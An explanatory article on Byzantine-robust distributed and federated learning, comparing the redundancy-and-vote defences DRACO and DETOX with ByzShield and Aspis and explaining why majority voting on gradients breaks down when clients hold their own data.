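# Why majority-vote Byzantine defences such as DRACO and DETOX fail when clients hold the training data

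## Byzantine workers, gradient averaging and who holds the data

Distributed training splits the work of fitting one machine-learning model among many computers. A central server keeps the current model. The other machines do most of the arithmetic and send their results to the server, which combines them to update the model. Problems arise when some machines return false results, either because their hardware is faulty or because an attacker controls them.

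*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence in which several machines do the same calculation on the same data and the server accepts the answer that most of them return. DETOX (2019) builds on the same idea. Both suit a server that owns the data. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay on people's phones or inside hospitals, so the server has no data to hand out, and it is unclear what the machines could vote on.

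### One step of training

For present purposes a model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w. A loss function ℓ(w; x) measures how badly the model does on a single training example x. The gradient of the loss is another list, as long as w, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching parameter goes up. Moving w a short way in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss on that example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this move over and over with examples drawn at random. The mini-batch version averages the gradients of a small random set of examples, the batch, before each move. For a batch of k examples with gradients g₁ to gₖ, and a step size γ (the learning rate), one step is

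w(new) = w − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, that should be close to the training examples, and the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². The gradient is then w − x. If w is 5 and the batch holds the examples 4, 3, 2 and 3, the gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 2. Their average is 2, so a learning rate of 0.5 moves w from 5 to 4, which is closer to the examples' average of 3. Real models can have billions of parameters, but the step has the same form.

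SGD is easy to distribute because an average can be computed in parts. At the start of a round, the server sends the current w to n workers. Each worker computes the gradients for its share of the batch and returns their sum or average. The server combines the n reports, uses the result to update w, and begins the next round. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses a synchronous version in which the server treats a worker that sends nothing as if it had sent a vector of zeros. Most defences against false reports build on this scheme, according to the survey *Byzantine Machine Learning*, and differ mainly in how the server combines the reports.

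### Byzantine participants

The term "Byzantine" for the worst kind of computer failure comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper compares a system of computers, some of them faulty, to a group of generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but the traitors "may do anything they wish".

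In training, a Byzantine worker is one that may send the server any vector at all. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) contrasts this with the much milder assumption of a crash fault, in which a machine works correctly until it stops and falls silent. It adds that the number of Byzantine machines a method assumes, here f, is typically a crude upper bound on the true number. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication as causes, alongside deliberate attack. The standard model still assumes an attacker, and Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine workers see every other worker's report, know the server's combining rule and coordinate with one another. This assumption is stronger than accidental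 faults require, but a guarantee that holds under it also covers them.

Lamport and colleagues proved that, in the generals' problem with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, because traitors can tell different generals different things. This well-known threshold does not carry over to the server round, where every worker reports once to a single machine that the theory assumes is reliable, so an honest majority can be enough.

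But plain averaging fails against a single Byzantine worker. In the toy case, with each of the four examples held by a different worker, the honest reports would be 1, 2, 3 and 2. If the fourth worker is Byzantine and its controller wants an average of −10, the four reports must add up to −40. The other three add up to 6, so the fourth worker sends −46. The server computes (1 + 2 + 3 − 46)/4 = −10, and the step moves w from 5 to 10, away from the data. To get an average of −1,000, the worker would send −4,006. The same method works in any number of dimensions. To make the average of n reports equal a chosen vector U, the worker sends n·U minus the sum of the other reports.

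Weighting the reports does not help. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine worker can dictate the outcome of any linear combination in which every report has a non-zero weight. The server could set that worker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which worker was Byzantine.

Discarding extreme reports such as −4,006 is not much of a defence on its own. Yang and colleagues concede that such large messages are likely to expose the sender, but point out that attackers have subtler strategies. Yin and colleagues found that even false reports of moderate size, which are hard to detect, can reduce accuracy considerably when only a few machines send them.

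### Who holds the data

None of this depends on where the training examples came from, but the possible remedies do. In a data centre, the operator stores the whole dataset centrally, so the server can shuffle it, split it into batches and assign any batch to any worker, or the same batch to several workers.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for the opposite situation. Phones hold photographs and typed messages that would be valuable for training, but their owners may not want them on a company's servers. Federated learning leaves this data on the phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the participating devices, which are called clients. Each selected client computes an update from its own examples and returns only that update. In the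 simplest version, the update is a gradient, and the server averages the gradients, weighting each by the client's number of examples. In the better-known version, Federated Averaging, each client takes several SGD steps and returns the resulting parameters, which the server averages. The two versions are equivalent when each client takes a single step on all its data.

In both, the server ends the round by taking a weighted average, so a single Byzantine client can influence the result as much as the worker that sent −46 could. Yin and colleagues argue that the federated setting increases the danger because the owners' devices are less predictable than machines in a cluster and more open to coordinated attack.

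Federated learning has since spread from phones to institutions. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey with several dozen contributors, call the two forms cross-device and cross-silo, and compare both with training in a data centre. The main differences, with their typical figures, are these:

| | Data centre | Cross-silo federated | Cross-device federated |
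|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Machines in one cluster | Organisations such as banks or hospitals | Phones and other personal devices |
| Typical number | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Access to the data | Any machine can read any part | Each client reads only its own | Each client reads only its own |
| Division of the data | Free to change at any time | Fixed | Fixed |
| Availability | Almost constant | Almost constant | A fraction of clients at any moment |

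Google's mobile keyboard, Gboard, is a cross-device example. Such a training task may draw on a million devices or far more, but Avent and colleagues estimate that only 50 to 5,000 are selected for one round, and a given phone will probably take part once or never. They expect 5 per cent or more of a round's participants to drop out, for example because a phone has been unplugged from its charger. In a cross-silo task, a group of banks might train a fraud detector together. In that setting, the server can identify each client, and each client takes part in nearly every round.

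The harm one Byzantine client can do depends on how many clients there are. Avent and colleagues observe that an adversary who controls one client may not matter at all in a cross-device system but could have an enormous effect in a cross-silo one. If one of ten hospitals is compromised, a tenth of the reports are false in every round.

Clients' datasets also differ, since each reflects one person's habits or one hospital's patients. McMahan and colleagues warned from the start that a single user's data will not represent the whole population. These differences, usually called heterogeneity, limit what any defence can guarantee.

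The word "decentralised" has more than one meaning in this literature. Yang and colleagues reserve it for systems with no central server, where machines exchange messages only with their neighbours, though they acknowledge that there is no consensus on the usage. Avent and colleagues also distinguish federated learning from "fully decentralized" peer-to-peer learning, yet they describe federated training data as decentralised. Below, the word refers to who holds the data. Training is decentralised when the examples stay with clients and the server cannot see, copy or reassign them, even if the server picks the participants, sends out the model and combines every update.

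### Two families of defence

Lamport and colleagues needed a rule by which a general could turn conflicting reports into one value. They named two natural choices: the majority value, if there is one, or the median. Defences for distributed training fall into much the same two groups.

The first family, robust aggregation, allows for differences between honest reports by replacing the average with a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result. The median is the simplest example. For the toy reports −46, 1, 2 and 3, it is 1.5, the midpoint of the two middle values, while the honest average is 2. If the Byzantine worker had sent a million instead of −46, the median would have been 2.5, and no false report can push it outside the range from 1.5 to 2.5. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median of n numbers always lies between two honest values when n is greater than 2f, because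 the Byzantine reports are too few to fill either half of the sorted list. For gradients with many entries, Yin and colleagues take the median of each coordinate separately. Their alternative, the trimmed mean, drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes a related method in which the server sorts the reports into groups, averages each group and takes the geometric median of the group averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. This method tolerates Byzantine machines up to just under half of the total.

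Robust aggregation needs only the clients' reports, so it can run on client-held data without changing who stores what. But its result can be inaccurate. In the example, the server took a step based on 1.5 when the true average was 2, and it could not detect the error. Robust aggregation can also ignore honest clients whose data is unusual. If three honest clients report 0, 0 and 9, their average is 3 but their median is 0, so the client with unusual data has no influence on the result. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such rules, includes several preliminary steps that bring honest updates closer together, because robust rules can treat honest updates as outliers and discard them.

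The second family, repeated computation, tries to remove the error altogether. The server gives the same examples to several workers and compares their answers. If three workers each receive the example whose gradient is 2, and one of them is Byzantine, the reports might be 2, 2 and −46. Two of the three are identical, so the server accepts 2 and takes exactly the step it would have taken with no Byzantine worker present. Chen and colleagues trace the principle to John von Neumann, who in the 1950s used redundancy and majority votes to get accurate results from circuits with unreliable parts. The drawback is that three machines in this example do the work of one. Blanchard and colleagues had considered an extreme form, in which every machine processes the same sample, and rejected it because that much copying and recomputing would defeat the purpose of distributing the work. DRACO and DETOX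 instead repeat each calculation on a limited number of workers.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered letting the machines agree on an update without sharing the data behind it. The machines would then be unable to check that anyone had computed the chosen update correctly from real data, which gave the researchers a reason in 2017 to look for another design. The same problem is normal in federated learning, because only the client that sent an update holds the examples behind it.

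Avent and colleagues wrote that defences relying on redundancy generally assume that the server has direct access to the data or can shuffle them globally, and so are "not directly applicable in federated settings". They left open how to use such defences when the server cannot give one client's data to another machine to repeat the computation.

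## How DRACO and DETOX use repeated work and majority voting

DRACO and DETOX differ mainly in r, the number of workers that compute each gradient. DRACO sets r high enough for the vote to remove every false report. DETOX uses a much smaller r, lets a few false results through and relies on robust aggregation to limit the damage. Even when the server owns the data, DRACO requires heavy computation as the number of attackers, f, grows, and DETOX's guarantee holds only if attackers cannot choose which workers they control.

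### Allocation, encoding and decoding in DRACO

Chen and colleagues describe a round of training with an allocation matrix, an encoder and a decoder.

The allocation matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each gradient in the batch. An entry is 1 if that worker computes that gradient, and 0 if not. To keep the notation simple, Chen and colleagues assume n workers and n gradients, which makes the matrix square. The redundancy ratio r is the number of ones divided by n, which is both the average number of gradients per worker and the average number of workers per gradient.

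The encoder is the rule a worker uses to turn its gradients into the single vector it sends to the server. Because a worker sends one vector however many gradients it computes, repeating the work adds computation but hardly any traffic. The decoder is the rule the server uses to turn the n vectors it receives into one update.

Ordinary distributed SGD fits the same description. Its matrix has ones only on the diagonal, each worker sends its one gradient unchanged, and the decoder takes the average. Replacing the average with a geometric median gives robust aggregation. DRACO changes all three components so that the decoder always returns the true sum of the gradients, no matter what up to f of the workers send. Chen and colleagues allow these workers to have unlimited computing power, access the whole dataset, know the defence fully and communicate freely with one another.

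This exact recovery makes every step the same as it would have been without an attack, so the final model is the same too, and any existing proof that the training method converges still applies. Proofs for median-based rules often need extra assumptions, such as a convex loss function, which neural networks generally don't have.

### Why exact recovery takes 2f + 1 copies

Exact recovery with f Byzantine workers requires r to be at least 2f + 1. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

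Suppose only 2f workers compute a gradient g, which is either +1 or −1. In the first case, g is +1 and f of the 2f workers are Byzantine. They send exactly what honest workers would have sent if g had been −1. In the second case, g is −1 and the other f of the 2f workers are Byzantine. They send what honest workers would have sent if g had been +1. In both cases, the server receives f messages that fit +1 and f that fit −1. The remaining workers did not compute g, so their messages do not depend on it. The decoder therefore receives the same input in both cases and must return the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

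With one more copy, for a total of 2f + 1, the f + 1 honest workers outnumber the f Byzantine ones. No choice of encoder and decoder can work with fewer copies. At most n workers can compute each gradient, so f can be at most (n − 1)/2. With 45 workers, the server can tolerate 22 Byzantine ones, but only if every worker computes the gradients for the entire batch.

### The repetition code and the cyclic code

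Chen and colleagues give two designs that achieve the minimum, of which only the repetition code uses a plain majority vote. The server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, and all members of a group compute the same gradients and send their sum. (The paper's text describes 2f + 1 groups, but its matrix and proof use groups of 2f + 1 workers, as the vote requires.) In each group, the server accepts the vector that more than half of the members sent, then adds up the accepted vectors from all the groups.

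With 15 workers and f = 2, for example, there are three groups of five. Each worker computes its group's five gradients and sends their sum. The attacker gains nothing by choosing which groups the two Byzantine workers are in, because the identical honest reports win the vote either way. They win three to two if both Byzantine workers are in the same group, and four to one in each affected group if they are in different groups.

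The code requires n to be a multiple of 2f + 1. The server can find a majority in a single pass through the reports, so its work grows in proportion to n, whereas the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed needs work that grows with n².

The cyclic code reaches the same result without voting. The n gradients form a circle, and each worker computes 2f + 1 consecutive ones, starting one place further round than its neighbour. It then sends a weighted sum of them, using complex numbers as weights. Chen and colleagues derive the weights from the Fourier transform so that honest messages always satisfy 2f known linear equations. When the server applies these equations to the messages it receives, the honest contributions cancel, leaving only the false additions. From these it identifies the workers responsible, discards their messages and combines the rest into the exact sum of the gradients.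 Because this search uses a random vector, the guarantee holds with probability 1 rather than in every case.

### What DRACO achieved and what it cost

Chen and colleagues tested both codes on a cluster of 45 workers and one server rented from Amazon. In each round they picked one, three or five workers at random to be Byzantine. These workers sent either −100 times their true gradient or a vector with −100 in every position. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and judge film reviews. They compared the codes with plain averaging and a version of the geometric median.

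DRACO reached the target accuracy in every experiment, as expected from the theory. Plain averaging could fail with a single Byzantine worker, and the geometric median usually worked but took longer. On CIFAR-10, with reversed gradients and the 18-layer network ResNet-18, DRACO's repetition code reached accuracies of 80 to 88 per cent between 2.6 and 5.5 times as fast as the geometric median. DRACO also reached 90 per cent, which the geometric median never did.

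The timings for ResNet-152, a larger network, are split into four parts, and each total is their sum. All are average seconds per round with five Byzantine workers sending the constant vector.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 0 | 212.3 | 254 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 68 |
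| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 75 |

With f = 5, the theorem requires at least 11 copies of each gradient, and the time spent computing gradients rose about twelvefold. DRACO was still much faster than the geometric median, which took the server 212 seconds a round, but a DRACO round took more than twice as long as one with no defence.

Two features of the test favour DRACO. First, the geometric median is slow to compute. The median of each coordinate is much faster to compute, and in a later experiment described below it trained faster than either voting scheme. Second, the batch held only 180 images, so without repetition each worker would have had only four to process. If each had ten times as many, and computing time grew in proportion, DRACO would take over 200 seconds a round to compute gradients, and its lead over the geometric median would almost vanish.

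Communication time can also mask the extra computation that repetition requires. When Chen and colleagues raised f from 1 to 7 in a test with 15 workers, total running time did not increase much, probably because sending the vectors took longer than computing them. But at f = 7 the minimum r is 15, so every worker processed the whole batch. The 15 machines together therefore processed no more data per round than one machine would, which is the arrangement Blanchard and colleagues had rejected.

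Chen and colleagues ended by asking whether a server could save computation by recovering the sum only approximately, since slightly inexact updates often do little harm to the model. Largely the same researchers developed DETOX as an answer.

### How DETOX works

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, keep the groups and the vote but make the groups smaller than exact recovery would require. The server carries out these steps:

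1. Before training begins, it divides the n workers at random into n/r groups of r, where r is an odd number. The groups stay the same for the whole run.
2. In each round, it draws a batch of examples at random and splits it into n/r parts, one for each group.
3. It sends the current model and the group's part of the batch to every worker in that group.
4. It receives one vector from each worker. Honest workers send the average gradient over their part, and Byzantine workers send anything they like.
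5. For each group, it accepts the vector that more than half of the members sent. If there is no such vector, it uses a vector of zeros.
6. It combines the n/r winning vectors, called votes, by robust aggregation. It sorts them at random into clusters, applies one rule within each cluster (the mean, for example) and another rule to the results (such as the coordinate-wise median).
7. It uses the result to take one SGD step.

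The zero vector in step 5 is rarely needed. Honest members of a group send identical vectors, so a group can lack a majority only if most of its members are Byzantine and those members don't all send the same vector.

A group's vote is corrupted only if the group has more Byzantine members than honest ones. When few workers are Byzantine and the groups are random, this seldom happens. Write ε for the Byzantine share of the workers, f/n. Rajput and colleagues prove that the expected number of corrupted votes is at most

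2f · [40ε(1 − ε)]^((r−1)/2) / r

provided that ε is below 1/40 and r is greater than 3. The exponent makes the difference. If one worker in 80 is Byzantine, the expression in square brackets is just under a half, so adding two workers to every group more than halves the bound. An r of 3 + 2 log₂ f is then enough to bring the expected number of corrupted votes down to one or fewer. For 16 Byzantine workers among 1,280, that means groups of 11, where DRACO would need groups of 33.

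After the vote, robust aggregation has fewer vectors to process, and only a few of them are false. Rajput and colleagues show that the final gradient is then nearly as accurate as one from a batch with no Byzantine workers. The proof assumes that the gradients of all examples come from one common distribution, which is natural when the server samples at random from its own dataset.

### The experiment with 45 workers

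In the DETOX experiments, Rajput and colleagues divided 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, into groups of three. The server therefore had 15 majority votes to combine, and two Byzantine workers in the same group were enough to corrupt that group's vote.

There are 14,190 ways to choose three workers out of 45. In 400 of these, the group has two Byzantine workers and one honest one, and in 10 all three are Byzantine. The chance that a randomly chosen group has a Byzantine majority is therefore 410/14,190, or about 2.9 per cent, and the expected number of corrupted votes over 15 groups is 0.43. Voting reduces the share of false results from 11 per cent (five of the 45 reports) to an average of 2.9 per cent of the votes.

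The number of corrupted votes varies around this average. About 60 per cent of random groupings leave none, 37 per cent leave one and 3 per cent leave two. Since DETOX draws the groups only once, a grouping that leaves corrupted votes will do so for the whole run if the same workers remain Byzantine.

The hardest test used an attack called "a little is enough". The Byzantine workers use their own gradients to estimate the mean and spread of all the workers' gradients in each coordinate, then all send the mean shifted by a chosen multiple of the spread. This vector looks much like an honest one, so rules that look for outliers tend to accept it. Rajput and colleagues paired DETOX with three robust rules: the coordinate-wise median; Multi-Krum, which keeps the vectors closest to others; and Bulyan, which makes a similar selection and then applies a form of trimmed mean. They trained ResNet-18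 on CIFAR-10 and VGG13 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, and measured accuracy on test images.

| Robust rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

The design of the vote explains these large gains. A robust rule compares gradients from different examples, which differ even when every worker is honest, so a small false shift can pass unnoticed. Members of a DETOX group work on the same examples, so their honest reports are identical and any shift, however small, makes a report differ from the majority.

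DETOX added modest work compared with DRACO. Each worker processed 96 examples a round instead of 32, and the server aggregated 15 vectors instead of 45. For some aggregation rules, the smaller number of vectors saved more time than the extra computation took, and Rajput and colleagues report rounds up to three times as fast.

But the experiment does not confirm the theorem, because it does not meet the theorem's conditions. One worker in nine was Byzantine, far above the limit of one in 40, and r was 3, while the general bound requires r to be greater than 3. A separate lemma for groups of three does apply. It limits the expected number of corrupted votes to at most 0.70, and the exact figure of 0.43 is within that limit. The guarantee about the accuracy of the final gradient has stricter conditions. It allows at most one Byzantine worker in 80, so f = 5 would require at least 400 workers,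 in groups of at least nine. At the scale of these tests, the case for DETOX depends on the measured accuracies and on the assumption that Byzantine workers are spread at random.

### When the attacker chooses the workers

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) challenges the assumption of random placement. Its attacker knows which workers share a batch and chooses which f workers to control in every round. The attacker's best plan is then to control a bare majority in as many groups as possible. In groups of three, that takes two workers per group, so an attacker with five Byzantine workers can corrupt two groups and has one worker left over.

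In the 45-worker experiment, this gives two corrupted votes out of 15, or 13.3 per cent. That is worse than the 11.1 per cent of false reports that the server would have received with no repetition at all. Tripling the work has made the attacker's share of the result larger. In general, the attacker corrupts a share of the votes equal to

⌊f / ((r + 1)/2)⌋ · r/n

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

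The robust aggregation that follows the vote may still tolerate some corrupted votes. Rajput and colleagues set up Bulyan to tolerate two, although they did not present this as a defence against an attacker who chooses which workers to corrupt. Under such an attack, the theorem no longer guarantees that larger groups quickly make corrupted votes rare.

Random placement is a reasonable model of faulty hardware, or of an attacker who controls certain machines before the server draws the groups and cannot switch to others. It is a poor model of an attacker who can find out the groups and then break into particular machines. DETOX never redraws its groups, so such an attacker has the whole training run to do this. Drawing new groups each round would make knowledge of earlier groups useless, but it would not stop the attacker in *ByzShield*, who knows the current assignment before choosing which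 machines to corrupt. DRACO withstands even that attacker if r is at least 2f + 1, because no group can then have a Byzantine majority.

### Assignments that spread the workers out

The groups are vulnerable because all the workers in a group are assigned the same work. Two Byzantine workers in a group of three therefore control every result the group returns. ByzShield keeps the replication factor r small but assigns the work so that any two workers share very little of it.

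With 15 workers and r = 3, a server using groups would split the batch into five parts, whereas ByzShield splits it into 25 and places them in a five-by-five grid. It assigns the parts using a Latin square, a grid of the same size filled with five symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each symbol stands for a worker, which computes the five parts in the cells where that symbol appears. One Latin square therefore assigns the whole batch once across five workers, and three different squares assign it three times across all 15.

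Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy choose mutually orthogonal squares, so a symbol from one square and a symbol from another coincide in exactly one cell. Two workers from different squares therefore share exactly one part, and two from the same square share none. In their example, one worker computes parts 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and another computes 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22. If both are Byzantine, they can outvote the third worker on part 0, but they have no majority on any other part. They corrupt one part in 25, whereas two Byzantine workers in the same DETOX group would corrupt one in five.

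*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) extends the idea with a scheme called Aspis, which assigns a separate part of the batch to every possible set of r workers. With 15 workers and r = 3, there are 455 such sets, and any two workers share 13 parts.

This much overlap lets the server look for Byzantine workers before it counts votes. It draws a graph in which a line joins two workers if they agree on all the parts they share. Honest workers always agree with one another, so they form a clique (a group in which every pair is joined) of at least n − f workers. If the graph has just one largest clique, the server treats its members as honest and ignores the other workers. Byzantine workers that send false gradients on all their parts without coordinating disagree with every honest worker, so they are easy to find.

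Attackers who coordinate can avoid detection, but only by being truthful on many parts where they could have won the vote. With seven workers, suppose that workers 1, 2 and 3 are Byzantine, and that they disagree with workers 4, 5 and 6 but always agree with worker 7. The server then finds two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and cannot tell which is honest. It falls back on majority votes followed by a robust rule such as the median. Konstantinidis and colleagues prove that f Byzantine workers can corrupt at most C(2f, r)/2 parts, where C(2f, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from 2f. For f = 5 and r = 3, that is 60 parts out of 455.

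For each scheme, the table shows the share of gradients that an attacker can corrupt by choosing workers optimally, with n = 15 and r = 3. The column for no repetition is f/n.

| f | No repetition | DETOX groups | ByzShield | Aspis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 40% | 32% | 13.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24.2% |
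| 7 | 46.7% | 60% | 56% | 40% |

Against this attacker, DETOX's groups never do better than no repetition, and they usually do worse. ByzShield has a clear advantage while f is small, but almost none at f = 5, and at f = 6 it gives the server a larger share of false gradients than no repetition would. Aspis does best in every row. The 2f + 1 bound still applies to all the schemes, so three copies of each gradient allow exact recovery against only one Byzantine worker, and every column contains some corruption from f = 2 on.

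These shares affect the trained model's accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10 with the strongest attacks, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy found that ByzShield was about 20 per cent more accurate on average than earlier schemes. In one test with 25 workers, r = 5 and nine Byzantine workers, the attacker corrupted 60 per cent of DETOX's votes. The model's accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, the same as random guessing among ten classes, even though the Byzantine workers only reversed their gradients, a relatively weak attack. ByzShield still reached a fairly high accuracy with 36 per cent of its gradients corrupted, but Multi-Krum without any repetition did better in the same setting.

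Konstantinidis and colleagues report that Aspis achieved at least 35 per cent higher accuracy on average than the plain median and DETOX under the "a little is enough" attack, with two or four Byzantine workers out of 15. They ran some of these tests twice with different random seeds. Aspis's results were almost identical, but those of the older methods varied noticeably, which is a reason to treat accuracies from single runs with caution.

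Better placement requires more communication and slows training. ByzShield and Aspis repeat each gradient no more often than DETOX does for the same r, but each worker must send a separate vector for every part so the server can vote on it. In the 15-worker example, each worker sends five vectors under ByzShield and 91 under Aspis, compared with one under DETOX or DRACO. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy timed a full training run with three Byzantine workers at 3.14 hours for the plain coordinate-wise median, 4 hours for DETOX and 10.81 hours for ByzShield. Aspis took up to five times as long as other schemes for the same number of passes through the data.

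Aspis also requires large batches, because each batch must divide into 455 parts. Some of the tests used 14,560 examples per batch, compared with 480 for DETOX. Large batches can slow training and produce models that perform worse on new data, and Konstantinidis and colleagues think they explain Aspis's weaker results against simple attacks. Their variant Aspis+ needs only 35 parts for 15 workers. It shuffles the assignment every round and accumulates disagreements over several rounds. In their experiments it found all the Byzantine workers within about five rounds, but those workers were chosen at random and changed only every 50 rounds. The researchers recommend the full version of Aspis against an attacker who chooses new workers every round.

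## Why a vote on gradients needs identical inputs

A majority vote can identify the correct gradient only if honest machines would all send exactly the same one. In DRACO and DETOX, that depends on five premises about the workers in each group:

1. All honest workers start the round with the same model parameters.
2. They compute gradients on the same examples.
3. They make the same random choices along the way.
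4. Their arithmetic produces the same digits.
5. More than half of the group is honest.

If the first four conditions hold, the honest reports are identical. If the fifth also holds, they outnumber the Byzantine reports, so the vector with more than half the votes is correct.

Workers in the same group must also make the same random choices. Training programs often alter images at random to give the model more variety, and Rajput and colleagues cropped and flipped theirs. If two workers crop the same photograph differently, they compute gradients on different images. The DETOX paper does not explain how the members of a group kept their choices the same. The server could have sent them all the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence.

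Without these premises, agreement is poor evidence of honesty, because colluding attackers can agree on any vector they like, whereas honest workers agree only because they have all done the same calculation.

### Five participants, with and without copies

Suppose each gradient is a single number, and two members of a five-member group collude to send −10. If the members are workers with copies of the same batch, the three honest ones all send 1.0. If they are clients with their own data, the honest ones send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. The table shows what different aggregation rules return in each case.

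| Rule | Copies: 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, −10, −10 | Separate data: 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, −10, −10 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half, otherwise zero (DETOX) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Most frequent value | 1.0 | −10 |
| One-pass Boyer–Moore vote, unchecked | 1.0 | −10 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Every rule except the average gives the right answer when the reports are computed from copies of the same data. If each report is computed from separate data, the only two that match are the false ones, so choosing the most frequent value selects the attackers' value.

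The Boyer–Moore vote is the fast method that Chen and colleagues cite for DRACO. The server goes through the reports once, keeping one candidate and a counter. A report that matches the candidate adds one to the counter, and any other report subtracts one. When the counter is at zero, the next report becomes the candidate. With separate data, suppose the reports arrive in the order 1.0, 0.8, −10, 1.3, −10. The first four cancel in pairs, and the last −10 wins. If the two false reports had arrived first, 1.3 would have won. The method always finds a majority value if there is one, and there is one when clients hold copies of the same data and most of them are honest. Without that guarantee, the server needs a second pass to count the candidate's votes. Here it would find that −10 has only two votes out of five and reject it.

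DETOX's rule also rejects −10, but the zero it returns contains no information from the honest clients. If the clients in every group held different data, every group would return zero even without an attacker, and the model would never change. Only a group with a Byzantine majority could return anything else.

DRACO's cyclic code solves equations instead of counting votes, but it also needs identical inputs. Honest contributions cancel in those equations only if the workers assigned the same gradient compute the same value for it. If each client holds separate data, nearly every honest message would appear to contain an error, and the decoder can correct only f such messages.

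### Data from the same distribution

The vote fails even if every client draws its examples from the same distribution, because the clients still hold different samples and so compute different gradients.

For one coordinate, let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The average over a batch of b independent examples has variance σ²/b. If two clients draw separate batches, the variances add, so the difference between their gradients has variance

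σ²/b + σ²/b = 2σ²/b

If σ is 2.5 and b is 100, for example, each report has a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly the spread of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. The difference between two reports has a standard deviation of about 0.35. That figure shrinks only with the square root of b, so making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples. Standard 32-bit numbers near 1 are about a ten-millionth apart. Each client would need about 10¹⁵ examples per batch to bring the typical difference down to that spacing, and the two reports could still differ in the last digit. A real vote would also need every other coordinate to match.

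Results also differ between DETOX groups because of sampling noise, so the server combines them by robust aggregation instead of a second vote.

### Counting similar gradients as equal

An obvious repair is to treat two reports as equal if they are close enough. Suppose the server allows a difference of up to 0.3, finds the report with the most others within that distance, and averages it with those neighbours. With separate data, the honest report of 1.0 is within 0.3 of both 0.8 and 1.3, while the two reports of −10 are close only to each other. The server therefore averages the three honest reports and gets 1.03, as intended.

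But this works only because −10 was a poor choice by the attackers. If they send 0.5 instead, the report with the most support is 0.8, whose cluster also contains 1.0 and both false reports. The server averages the cluster to get 0.7, which includes two false reports and leaves out an honest one, 1.3.

A smaller tolerance does not solve the problem. At 0.2, each honest report matches at most one other, so the honest clients can at best tie with the attackers' two reports of −10. The tolerance has to be wide enough to cover the differences between honest clients, which lets attackers hide false reports within it. Attackers can also push in the same direction every round, so their errors add up while ordinary sampling noise tends to average out. The "a little is enough" attack exploits robust rules in a similar way.

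The problem grows with the size of the model. If two honest vectors have a million coordinates and typically differ by 0.35 in each, the straight-line distance between them is about 350. A tolerance that accepts this distance would also accept a vector that matches an honest one except in a single coordinate, where it is wrong by 350. The server could set a separate tolerance for each coordinate, but attackers could then shift every coordinate by its full tolerance at once.

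At this point the vote has become a form of robust aggregation, much like Multi-Krum, and it no longer recovers the exact gradient.

### When copies disagree

A tolerance is much more useful when honest reports differ only by rounding, which can happen even if every worker has the same batch. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers approximately, so the order of addition can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the next number the format can hold is 8 higher. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

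Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models split them differently. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that honest machines can therefore get different results from the same program, even if they follow the same arithmetic standard. The arrangement of data in memory can change the order of a sum even on a single device.

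An exact vote treats these tiny differences like any others. If the honest workers send 0.9999999, 1.0000000 and 1.0000001, the two colluders again have the only matching reports. The main comparisons in the DRACO and DETOX papers used rented machines of a single type, which makes identical arithmetic more likely than it would be on mixed hardware.

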